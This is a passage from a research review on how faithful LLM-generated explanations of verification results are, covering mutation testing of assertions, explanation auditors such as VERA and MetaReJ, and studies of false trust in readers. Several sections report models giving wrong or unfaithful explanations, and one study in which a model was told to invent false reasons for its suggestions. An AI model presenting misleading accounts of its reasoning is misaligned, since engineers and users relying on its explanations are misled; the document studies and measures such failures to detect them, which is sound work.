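### When a check passes for a trivial reason

A check can also pass because the property hardly constrains anything. Take the rule that the unit must acknowledge every request within two cycles. An engineer who wants to rule out requests during a reset might mistakenly tell the model checker that `req` is 0 in every cycle. No request would then arrive, so the assertion would pass vacuously, even if `ack` were stuck at 0. "The unit acknowledges every request within two cycles" would be a faithful explanation of the result, but the engineer would learn nothing about the circuit from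 it.

The model checker can detect this case if the engineer asks it to find a run in which `req` is 1. That search won't reveal an assertion that is too weak. An assertion that allows twenty cycles instead of two does test the requests that arrive, but it also passes on the circuit whose start-up task runs a cycle too long.

The Edinburgh researchers who had Claude explain counterexamples use planted faults to find both problems. As they describe in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, GPT-5.4 writes the assertions, and the system then tests them:

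1. It makes 20 copies of the circuit, each with one small fault.
2. It runs the same assertions on every copy under the same settings.
3. If an assertion fails, it has "killed" that copy. If they all pass, the copy survives.
4. If the kill rate is below 85%, GPT-5.4 sees the surviving copies and strengthens the assertions for another round.

The kill rate leaves out edits that no longer produce a meaningful circuit:

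kill rate = copies killed ÷ (all copies − invalid copies)

In the example with no requests, a copy with `ack` stuck at 0 would survive, which shows that the assertion never tests `ack`. With the twenty-cycle rule, a copy that acknowledges one cycle late would survive.

The researchers tried this on seven circuits and reported the best round for each:

| Circuit | Best round | Kill rate | What happened |
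|---|---|---|---|
| Serial receiver | 1 | 90.0% | Only changes to delay annotations survived |
| Complete serial port | 1 | 90.0% | Only changes to delay annotations survived |
| Small processor | 1 | 100% | Assertions checked each instruction |
| SHA-3 unit | 1 | 100% | Assertions specified the computation fully |
| Memory controller | 4 | 36.8% | Further rounds killed no more copies |
| Display controller | 2 | 90.0% | One round of strengthening helped |
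| Fourier-transform unit | 2 | 93.8% | One change to inactive code survived |

Many of the altered copies that no assertion caught had no real fault, so no assertion could have caught them. Some changed delay annotations, which matter in simulation but which the formal tool ignores. Others changed inactive code, which has no effect on the circuit.

The memory controller's low kill rate doesn't show whether its assertions are weak or strong, because some of the planted faults changed timing settings and their effects didn't appear within the 500 cycles that the proof covered. An assertion checked over 500 cycles can't catch a fault that first causes trouble in cycle 600, so an explanation of a pass should give the number of cycles covered.

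Lean statements can be trivial as well. Jana and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash translate theorems from Mizar, an older library of machine-checked mathematics, into Lean. An automatic check classified 4,517 of the 9,374 translations that compiled as degenerate. In 70 translations, the conclusion was `True`, which Lean can prove whatever the original theorem was. A language model acting as judge accepted 10 of these 70 as faithful.

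A high kill rate has limits too. With 20 copies per round, 90% can mean 18 kills, and small planted faults may not resemble the mistakes that designers make. GPT-5.4 was also given the circuit's code when it wrote the assertions, so it could have turned an existing fault into a requirement. Given the circuit with the start-up fault, a model might write an assertion that `busy` stays at 1 for two cycles after a reset. The assertion would pass on that circuit and kill any copy in which `busy` drops after one cycle, as the designer intended. An engineer who read only that the assertion had passed and had killed the altered copy would mistake the fault for intended behaviour.

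## Can software detect an unfaithful explanation?

People who knew the right answer graded many of the explanations discussed so far, but an engineer with a new failure has only the artifact and the explanation. Researchers have tried to check one against the other automatically by rebuilding the artifact from the explanation, having the model state its claims in a form a program can check, and questioning the model until it contradicts itself.

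### Rebuilding the certificate from the text

If an explanation covers an artifact fully and correctly, someone who has read only the explanation should be able to reconstruct the artifact. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) turns this idea into a test. A certificate is the record a verifier produces as evidence for its verdict. It can be a counterexample trace, or it can support a positive result, for example by listing a set of states that the system never leaves.

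Their certificates describe financial compliance procedures, with states such as `SanctionsScreening`. The system works like this:

1. A small neural network turns the certificate into a few sentences. It copies the state names from the certificate and generates the words around them.
2. A second network receives the sentences without the certificate and writes a new certificate from them.
3. An ordinary program breaks both certificates into facts, such as "`RegCheck` is one of the base states", and compares them.

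The program computes soundness and completeness from the facts in the rebuilt certificate, not from the claims in the text. It rejects the explanation if even one fact is wrong.

One of their examples is a failed proof by induction. The certificate lists the states used in the base case, those used in the induction step, and a counterexample:

| Part | Original certificate | Rebuilt certificate |
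|---|---|---|
| Base states | `ComplianceGate`, `AuditTrail`, `RegCheck` | The same |
| Step states | `TransactionLog`, `FinalApproval` | `RegCheck`, `FinalApproval` |
| Counterexample | `RegCheck` → `TransactionLog` → `ViolationState` | The same |

The first network had written that the step set contains `RegCheck` and `FinalApproval`. The rebuilt certificate therefore has eight facts, but only seven are in the original, so soundness is 7/8 and the program rejects the explanation. A search for invented names would have missed this error, because `RegCheck` is a real state in the wrong place. An explanation that only omits a state can still pass, because every fact in the rebuilt certificate may be correct.

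On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the system's explanations passed. Rodriguez and colleagues also had GPT-4o, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the two roles in all 16 combinations. The best pair, with Opus 4.5 in both roles, reached 76.1%. But the trained networks had many more attempts:

| Method | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single setting | 61.7% |
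| Trained networks, best setting for each type of certificate | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, choosing among 37 outputs | 90.0% |
| Best prompted pair, one attempt | 76.1% |

For about half of the certificate types, the system generated 37 candidates and kept the one with the highest completeness score. With one attempt each, the prompted models did better. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the prompted models could use the same selection method, but estimate that this would take about six minutes and cost 74 cents per certificate.

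Spelling also accounts for some of the difference. The program compares names character by character, so it treated `CounterPartyExposure` as an invented state because of the capital P. Misspelt and invented names were common in certificates reporting that a search found no violation. On these, the best pair passed 43% of the time and the trained networks 100%. That difference alone explains about a third of the overall gap, though some of the failures would not have misled anyone.

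The test can reject correct explanations and pass false ones. The second network made errors when rebuilding 3.6% of the reference explanations, which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore call 90.0% a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations. That would be true only if no false explanation passed, and choosing among 37 candidates makes it more likely that one does. In another experiment, they swapped two state names in each explanation, and 17.1% still passed. Some of these were probably still correct, because order doesn't matter in certificates that list a set of states.

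All the training texts came from 48 templates, four for each type of result. The pass rate fell to 82.4% on templates left out of training. The system also handles only 207 state names from one field, so any new field requires retraining. The researchers excluded certificates that require counting, because the network could not reliably copy numbers into its text.

A more basic limit is that the certificate can't record a cause. If an explanation added "because the sanctions list was out of date", the second network couldn't represent this claim, so the comparison would find nothing wrong. The test also can't catch an explanation that misstates what the system was supposed to do, because the templates refer to the rule only as "the property".

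### Making the model fill in a record

Hu and colleagues, whose manual audit found false or unverifiable claims behind many correct vulnerability verdicts, built an auditor called VERA to find such claims automatically. A program can't easily check prose, so VERA has the model fill in a structured record:

1. The relevant pointers, their initial states, the operations on them, and any aliases (different pointers to the same memory).
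2. The paths through the function, with the operations on each path in order and the change of state that each one causes.
3. Whether each kind of fault occurs.
4. The final verdict.

Memory can be null, allocated or freed. A use-after-free is an access to freed memory, and a leak is allocated memory that no pointer can reach.

In the cache function described earlier, an out-of-date comment led the model to believe that `cache_remove` releases the entry `e`. In the record, this mistake becomes a specific claim:

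| Operation | State of `e` after it |
|---|---|
| `cache_lookup` returns `e` | Allocated |
| `cache_remove` runs | Freed |
| The function reads `e->refs` | Freed, so this is a use-after-free |

VERA parses the source code and finds two calls to `free` and a later read of `e->name`, none of which are in the record. It also finds no basis for the claim that `cache_remove` frees anything.

VERA looks for eight types of failure. An ordinary program does most of the checking, and a language model handles the parts that require interpretation. The last column shows how many deliberately planted errors each check caught:

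| Failure type | Example | Main checker | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The record omits a call to `free` | Program | 53–68% |
| External assumption | The record relies on a comment about what a function does | Model | 20–100% |
| Wrong change of state | The record frees the memory before allocating it | Program | 100% |
| Alias error | `p` and `q` share memory, but only `p` changes to freed | Model | 17–100% |
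| Gap in the trace | The record follows a pointer but skips one of its operations | Program | 59–71% |
| Invented path | A step belongs to a path that the record never declares | Program | 100% |
| Reliance on dead code | The evidence is inside `if (0)`, which never runs | Program | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | The record finds a use-after-free but concludes "safe" | Program | 100% |

The ranges cover five kinds of memory and resource fault. For the two checks done by a model, they also cover three models. Mistral Large caught at least 90% of the planted assumptions, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 caught between 20% and 55%. The error in the cache example starts with such an assumption, though there the program also catches its consequences.

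Testing an auditor normally requires explanations that people have already marked, and these are scarce. Hu and colleagues instead adapted mutation, the method of planting small faults that the Edinburgh researchers used on circuits. They took records written by Claude Sonnet 5, preferably ones in which VERA had found nothing wrong, and made one change to each, such as deleting a step, flipping the verdict or adding a variable that doesn't exist. Thirteen kinds of edit produced about 2,800 altered records. A judge scores a success if it flags the type of error planted in the record, and a false alarm if it flags another type.

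The scores are perfect partly because the same people planned the edits and the checks. To find out whether the eight types cover real mistakes, they had three models freely list the errors in 3,000 unaltered records. Nearly all of the 41,365 errors listed fitted one of the types, but this doesn't show that the models were right about those errors.

VERA has only the code it is given, usually a single function, so it can't determine what an unseen function does and issues a warning instead. It also doesn't establish whether the vulnerability is real. VERA checks the record the model fills in, not the English explanation a developer will probably read, so it won't detect a misleading summary of a correct record.

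### How reliable are model judges?

A simpler approach is to ask another language model whether the explanation is right. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving model judges the altered records and instructions for the same eight checks. GPT-4.1 caught at most half of the wrong changes of state, and none for use-after-free faults. It also rejected a sound record about a Linux function, citing a change of state that appeared in neither the record nor the code.

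Mistral Large caught nearly all of the planted errors, but for some error types it raised false alarms on up to 26% of the other records. It did better than VERA's program on scope errors and gaps in the trace, catching 94–100% of them with almost no false alarms. Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats the model judge on every mechanical check, but their table contradicts this for Mistral.

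They also report that in 86.8% of the cases where VERA's mechanical checks found an error, a model judge that read a free-form explanation and gave an overall assessment found none. They describe this as VERA exposing 87% of the reasoning errors that model judges miss, but the figure is the share of VERA's findings that the judge missed. Nobody checked those findings against human labels.

As the experiment is described, the judge and VERA also read different texts. The judge read an ordinary explanation, while VERA read a record that the same model had produced separately for the same function. An error in the record may not appear in the explanation.

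The 86.8% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Depending on the judge model, VERA and the judge both found an error in 20–38% of cases and disagreed in 55–72%. Even if only VERA found an error in every disagreement, the judges would have missed only 59–78% of VERA's findings. The 86.8% may come from counting each type of error separately.

Other results in the same paper are better evidence that model judges are unreliable. In one comparison, a judge model read the same explanations under two sets of instructions, one that asked for an overall assessment and one that listed the eight types of failure. In 57–76% of cases, the two assessments disagreed on whether there was an error. The detailed instructions led the judges to report gaps in the trace in at least 76% of explanations, whereas VERA found such gaps in 26% of the records.

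VERA's flags are not very selective either. The published figures imply that its mechanical checks found an error in more than nine out of ten records, and did so almost as often when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that models are often right for the wrong reasons. It may also mean that many flags concern details that don't affect the verdict, since the record has to list every relevant pointer and operation in the function. Either way, a developer can't use the presence of a flag alone to decide which verdicts to trust.

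Model judges did better in some of the studies described earlier, where they could compare an explanation with a reference such as the known root cause or the original code. An engineer with a new failure can give a judge the code but not the root cause, which is not yet known.

### Cross-examining the model

MetaReJ, the detector that Nguyen Tung and colleagues built for explanations of program repairs, needs no reference answer. It assumes that a model that understands a bug will give consistent answers about similar programs. It works in four steps:

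1. Software rewrites the buggy program in two ways. Some versions keep the bug, for example with a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. Others behave differently, for example with `>=` changed to `>`. Test runs confirm that versions of the first kind fail the same tests as the original and that the others fail different ones.
2. The model receives its original patch and explains how to fix each new version.
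3. The same model is asked whether each new explanation also applies to the original program, and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure".
4. MetaReJ counts the contradictions. The answer should be "yes" for a version with the same bug and "no" for a version with a different one.

A wrong answer adds 1 to the count and "not sure" adds 0.5. With *N* versions of each kind,

violation score = total for all answers ÷ 2*N*

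Nguyen Tung and colleagues use five versions with the same bug and five with a different bug, and flag the original explanation if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the model answers "yes" twice, "no" twice and "not sure" once for the versions with the same bug. That adds 2.5. It then answers "yes" for four of the versions with a different bug, which adds 4. The score is 6.5/10, or 0.65, so MetaReJ flags the explanation. If the model answered "yes" for only two of the versions with a different bug, the score would be 0.45 and MetaReJ would not flag it.

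These are the results on the 1,756 explanations that people marked by hand. Precision is the share of flagged explanations that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong explanations that MetaReJ flagged. The last column follows from the other published figures.

| Repair system | Wrong explanations overall | Precision | Recall | Still wrong among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | about 72% |
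| ReInFix | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | about 42% |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | about 50% |

The precision looks less impressive beside the first column. A detector that flagged every explanation would have a precision of 0.875 on ThinkRepair, so MetaReJ's 0.96 is a modest gain. The gain on ReInFix, from 0.57 to 0.88, is much larger. (For MORepair, the other published figures imply a precision of about 0.86, not 0.91.)

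The last column matters more to a developer deciding whether to believe an explanation that passed. Most of the ThinkRepair explanations that passed were wrong. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, which would make a pass more trustworthy and a flag less so. If only 20% of explanations were wrong and MetaReJ performed as it did on ReInFix, about 12% of the explanations it passed would be wrong, and only 58% of those it flagged would actually be wrong.

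MetaReJ did better than asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, a method that caught only 9–38% of the wrong explanations. A model often repeats its mistake when the question stays the same. Rewriting the program makes a repeated mistake less likely, but still possible.

For example, ThinkRepair wrongly attributed the random-text bug to an "and" in a condition, and MetaReJ missed the error. When MetaReJ rearranged the code without changing the bug, the model gave the same explanation and confirmed that it applied to the original code. When MetaReJ deleted the whole condition, the model gave a different explanation and correctly answered that it did not apply to the original. Both answers matched the ones MetaReJ checks for, so it found no contradiction. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that MetaReJ most often missed errors because the model repeated a wrong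 explanation in this way.

They also had Claude Opus 4.5 answer the questions in the third step. Precision fell for all three systems, to between 0.76 and 0.92, and recall rose slightly for two of them, so the stronger model was not better at this step here. This doesn't show how well Claude would have judged the original explanation by reading it alongside the bug.

### Keeping only claims that a run can settle

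A consistent mistake can still conflict with what the program does. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a method that uses such conflicts to filter explanations of why an automated agent acts as it does. FAX splits a draft explanation into claims and looks for a test that could disprove each doubtful claim.

Suppose the draft states that an agent in a survival game made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. The test refutes the claim if the agent still makes the pickaxe, corroborates it if the agent's action changes as predicted, and is inconclusive if the edit is impossible or the result is unclear. Corroborated claims stay in the final explanation, refuted claims are removed or rewritten, and claims with inconclusive tests are left out or marked as uncertain.

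Kim, Mun and colleagues tested FAX on 41 questions about three agents trained to play the game. To score each explanation, a model derived five predictions from it. Each prediction specified a change to the game state and the action the agent would then take. Software made the change, ran the agent and checked whether it took the predicted action. On average, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best rival method and 17% for the same system without the tests. These percentages measure how well the explanations predict behaviour, not what share of their statements are true.

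In another version, the model reviewed and revised its draft without running any tests. It scored 18%, so this made almost no difference. Model judges gave explanations written with and without the tests nearly the same marks for informativeness, relevance and fluency, so an engineer could not have used those marks to tell which explanations better predicted the agent's behaviour.

The gain did not carry over to three simpler tasks with tables of data, where FAX scored 70% and the version without tests scored 71%. Kim and colleagues think general knowledge is often enough to predict the answers in these familiar datasets. FAX also used about 2.6 times as much text as the version without tests. All the game experiments used a single language model.

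None of these experiments involved a verification failure, but the principle suits verification because engineers can usually run the system they are checking. RTLDetective already reruns a circuit with a suspected value changed. Petiot and colleagues run a program on test inputs to confirm that it violates its specification. In Lean, a user can test a claim about a proof state by trying to prove it or its negation.

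However, successful runs of a system can't prove that an alert is a false alarm. Establishing that requires a proof or a sound analysis, such as EVIDENT's. Running the system also can't show what the designer intended.

### Four methods applied to one false sentence

The explanation used earlier to illustrate soundness makes a good test case:

> The request at cycle 1 is never acknowledged because busy stays high; the assertion fails at cycle 2 owing to a clock fault.

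None of these systems handles hardware traces. The table shows what three of the methods could establish about the main claims if someone adapted them.

| Claim | Reconstruction | Structured record | Running the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is never acknowledged (false) | Misses the error | Catches it only if the record covers later cycles | Refutes it |
| `busy` held the acknowledgement back (true) | Checks the values, not the cause | Checks the values and their order | Corroborates it |
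| The assertion fails at cycle 2 (false) | Catches the error | Catches the error | Refutes it |
| A clock fault is responsible (false) | Misses the error | Catches it if the model enters it | Inconclusive |

Reconstruction would not catch the word "never", because the rebuilt trace would have `ack` at 0 in all four cycles, as in the original. It could also raise a false alarm if the second network took "stays high" to mean that `busy` is still 1 at cycle 3, since the writer may have meant only cycles 1 and 2.

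With a structured record, the model would have to name a signal and a cycle for the clock fault. The trace contains no clock signal, so the program could reject the entry. But the model might mention the clock only in the English sentence, which the program would not check.

Cross-examination gives one score for the whole explanation. Suppose the model blames the clock again after someone renames the signals, but correctly gives another reason for a circuit in which `ack` is stuck at 0. If it also correctly identifies which of these explanations apply to the original circuit, its violation score is 0 and the false sentence passes. If the model contradicts itself often enough, MetaReJ flags the explanation but doesn't show which claim is wrong.

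Running the circuit gives the clearest answers. The verification tool reports the failure at cycle 3, not cycle 2. Running the simulation for one more cycle shows that "never" is wrong, because `ack` rises at cycle 4. Forcing `busy` to 0 at cycle 2 removes the failure. The claim about the clock still can't be tested, so a cautious system would leave it out. The engineer would then read only that `busy` held back the acknowledgement, which is true, but would still have to find out that the start-up task runs a cycle too long.

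## Do readers notice when an explanation is wrong?

Software can check only some of the claims in an explanation, so readers have to judge the rest. Asking readers how much they trust an explanation doesn't show whether they notice errors, because they may trust a false explanation as much as a true one.

Researchers at Arizona State University measure how often it isn't. They call this false trust:

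false trust = accepted answers that are wrong ÷ all accepted answers

Suppose a model explains ten traces and gets four wrong. An engineer accepts eight of the explanations, including three of the wrong ones. False trust is 3/8, or 37.5%, which is barely better than the 40% that would result from accepting all ten.

The engineer accepted 3/4, or 75%, of the wrong explanations. This rate differs from false trust, which is the chance that an accepted explanation is wrong.

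### The Arizona State experiment

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. They received $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgement.

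There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning that R1 had written before answering
- a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o mini
- an argument for the answer by DeepSeek-V3
- arguments for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
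|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The paper also gives 53.8% for correct judgements in the answer-only group, but only 53.1% fits the other figures. The rates in the first and last rows match 24 people, not 25.)

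Even the best groups judged correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In every group, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

One-sided arguments raised acceptance of answers from 57.3% to 66.0%. The increase was 13.6 percentage points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. With the model's full reasoning, acceptance rose by 14.6 points for right answers and hardly changed for wrong ones. People who saw no explanation had the highest false trust and made the fewest correct judgements. These results fit poorly with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds of explanation are "persuasive but not informative", because explanations that only persuaded people should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

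They suggest that the answer-only group did badly because its members knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That seems likely, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information. They also say that only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but in their table the summaries also did both.

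### How firm are the differences?

The statistical tests compare each group only with the one that saw both sides, so they don't test whether one-sided arguments changed anything relative to the answer alone. Of the 12 tests on people's judgements, two gave significant results:

- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided argument as with both sides (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017).
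- The odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with both sides (95% interval 0.53 to 0.97, p = 0.032).

These tests account for variation between people and between problems. The paper's simpler comparisons don't, and in those, both differences could be due to chance. The difference between the answer-only group and the group that saw both sides also depends on only a few judgements. Each group accepted 110 of 192 answers, but the group that saw both sides accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones.

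False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, and readers accept a share *w* of the wrong answers and *r* of the right ones, then

false trust = *pw* ÷ [*pw* + (1 − *p*)*r*]

In the experiment, *p* was 50%. If it had been 10% and people had accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 8.0% with one-sided arguments, 7.1% with both sides and 9.1% with the answer alone. These figures are much lower than 40–47%, but readers would still have accepted about half of the wrong answers. In practice, readers who rarely meet an error might also check less carefully.

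### Feeling helped

After each problem, participants in the four groups that saw explanations said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of what one would expect. R1 produced the full reasoning on the way to its answer. But people found the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding R1, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them afterwards from only the question and the answer.

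People also judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. A developer who asks users whether an explanation was helpful could therefore choose the format that makes errors hardest to notice.

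Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, the answer-only group judged 46.7% of the answers correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The group shown one-sided arguments judged 51.2% correctly, and the groups shown other formats judged between 56.7% and 58.9% correctly. When participants said they could solve the problem, the answer-only group was right 80.0% of the time, more often than any other group. These figures are less precise than the totals because each uses only part of a group's judgements, but they suggest that explanations matter most to readers who can't work out the answer themselves.

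### Earlier experiments on persuasion

Other experiments support the view that explanations make people more willing to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), participants classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, with suggestions from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the suggestion and the AI's confidence in it, while others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument for it. Each condition had about 100 people.

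With these explanations, people tended to be more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, most clearly on the beer reviews and the logic questions. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

A later experiment used explanations written by a language model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional assistant gave the wrong answer half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column below follows from the other two:

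| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

Explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but false trust fell slightly because acceptance of right answers rose even more. The one-sided arguments in the Arizona State experiment had the same effect. Reporting only false trust can therefore hide an increase in accepted errors.

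Participants accepted wrong answers so often partly because of how the questions were chosen. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural.

Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. FVDebug's sample report on the adding circuit also contained a contradiction of this kind.

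People accepted wrong answers less often when they were given sources, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't, though the people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. These sources were real and mostly accurate, and fake or inaccurate ones might make a wrong answer look better supported.

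People can also trust deliberately false explanations as much as honest ones when they judge each one separately. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who get headline suggestions from an AI. Some suggestions came with false reasons that the model had been told to make up. When people rated each suggestion separately, the type of explanation made no significant difference to their trust, but when they ranked several side by side, they trusted the ones with false reasons less.

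An engineer usually sees only one explanation of a failure, so the separate ratings are closer to that situation. But there is no correct headline, and the false reasons were about why the model had chosen a headline. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers would notice a wrong cycle number.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two more studies, both from 2026, in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

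### When checking is cheap

The tasks so far gave people little help in checking an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In the main task, people had to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the real one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot the error.

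Over-reliance here means the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The results depended on how much work the route saved:

- In small and medium mazes, highlighting made no clear difference. People could solve a small maze about as easily as they could check the route.
- In large mazes, highlighting reduced over-reliance. Solving one from scratch took a lot of effort, whereas following a coloured line was fairly easy.
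- When the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), people relied on the AI as much as they did with no route at all. They had to match each word to a place in the maze.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. This version had only 15 participants.
- With a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent, over-reliance fell.

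Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this account, better explanations can reduce over-reliance by making errors easier to find.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take a long time to find but can be quick to check.

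One review listed 29 tests of explanations in earlier studies and asked whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The team did better in all five cases where the reviewers judged that the explanation let people check the AI's suggestion. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's suggestion and confidence. The pattern is striking, but the reviewers classified the explanations after the results were known, which could have influenced their judgments.

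### Do arguments on both sides help?

A reader who can't check an answer directly may still benefit from hearing the case against it. The Arizona State experiment gives some support for this, but Bansal and colleagues had less success with a similar, earlier approach, in which they explained the AI's two most likely answers instead of only the first. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats on any of their three tasks. Showing the second explanation only when the AI was unsure made people follow its doubtful suggestions less often but didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

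Two differences between the experiments might explain the results. The reviews were easy enough for people to classify alone, so they needed a counterargument less. The second explanation also gave reasons for a different answer, whereas the Arizona State version criticized the given answer.

Even so, the counterarguments can be weak. In one example, R1 correctly evaluated an integral, and DeepSeek-V3 had to say why the answer might be wrong. It listed possible slips, such as losing a factor of ½, without checking whether R1 had made them. Objections like these apply to almost any calculation and can make a reader doubt a correct answer. In the experiment, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers when they saw both sides and 74.0% when they saw only the argument in favour, though this difference was not statistically significant.

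For the request-and-acknowledge trace, a useful counterargument would include something the engineer can look up. Suppose the explanation says that the start-up task runs too long. The counterargument could be, "`busy` is 1 at cycle 2, but this is a fault only if the specification says the task should have ended by then." "The diagnosis may have overlooked a timing problem" would be less useful because it gives the engineer nothing specific to check.

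### What carries over to verification

None of these experiments tested how many false explanations of traces, proof states or alerts engineers would accept, and none of the 29 tests that Fok and Weld list used the output of a formal verification tool. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but this section has to rely on evidence from other tasks.

The closest evidence in verification is the LeanSide study, in which students recognised most of the system's unfaithful translations and nearly all of its inaccurate feedback. But they were reading about their own proofs, and nobody had planted the errors.

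In the general experiments with exam problems, people read an explanation supporting an answer and judged whether the answer was right. But when a verification check fails, the engineer already knows that it failed and has to judge whether the explanation is right, so they can correctly trust the tool's report and still believe a false explanation of the failure.

The effect of checking effort probably does carry over, because many claims about a failure are easier to check than to discover. Finding the important value in a 300-cycle trace may take hours, but checking an explanation's claim that `busy` is 1 at cycle 2 takes seconds. Checking a causal claim takes more work, since the engineer has to rerun the circuit with `busy` forced to 0.

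Users of program verifiers and proof assistants can make similar checks. Someone who reads that *i* reaches 7 in the counting loop when *n* is 3 can run the program and see that *i* stops at 3. A Lean user can try to prove a claim they doubt.

The maze studies also suggest that the form of an explanation matters. A paragraph about a trace resembles the written directions, because the reader has to find each signal and cycle in another window. Marking the values on the waveform, as IBM's tool does with red dots, is closer to the highlighted route. An interface could go further and imitate the blue line by marking errors before anyone reads the explanation. For example, if a model writes that the assertion fails at cycle 2 and the tool reported cycle 3, software can mark the sentence as wrong. Links alone may not be enough, because few people opened the sources in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan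 and colleagues.

Other claims remain hard to check however the interface presents them. For example, dismissing an alert is harder than confirming one. Fok and Weld notice the same asymmetry in mazes, where a valid route proves that a way out exists but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is none. Rerunning the system also can't establish what the designer intended.

A check that takes little effort still helps only readers who know how to do it. A student who can't read a proof state, or an engineer who doesn't know how to force a signal in the simulator, is in much the same position as the people who judged answers to exam questions they couldn't solve. Readers who can check may still not bother when a deadline is close. The larger bonus in the maze studies made people more careful, and the risk of an expensive hardware fault might do the same, but nobody has measured this with engineers.

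A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take failures with known causes, write a correct explanation of each, and then change one cycle, signal or cause in half of the explanations. One group of engineers would see only the explanation, a second would also have the trace, and a third would have the trace with the values marked on it and a way to rerun the circuit. Comparing how many false explanations each group accepted, and how many correct ones it rejected, would show how much being able to check helps.

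## Do the explanations help people find and fix the fault?

A developer reads an explanation of an alert to decide whether the alert is real and, if so, how to repair the code. Researchers can grade both decisions against a known answer. Most also ask people to rate how clear or useful the explanation is, and these ratings are usually more favourable than the grades.

### Better liked than the plain alert

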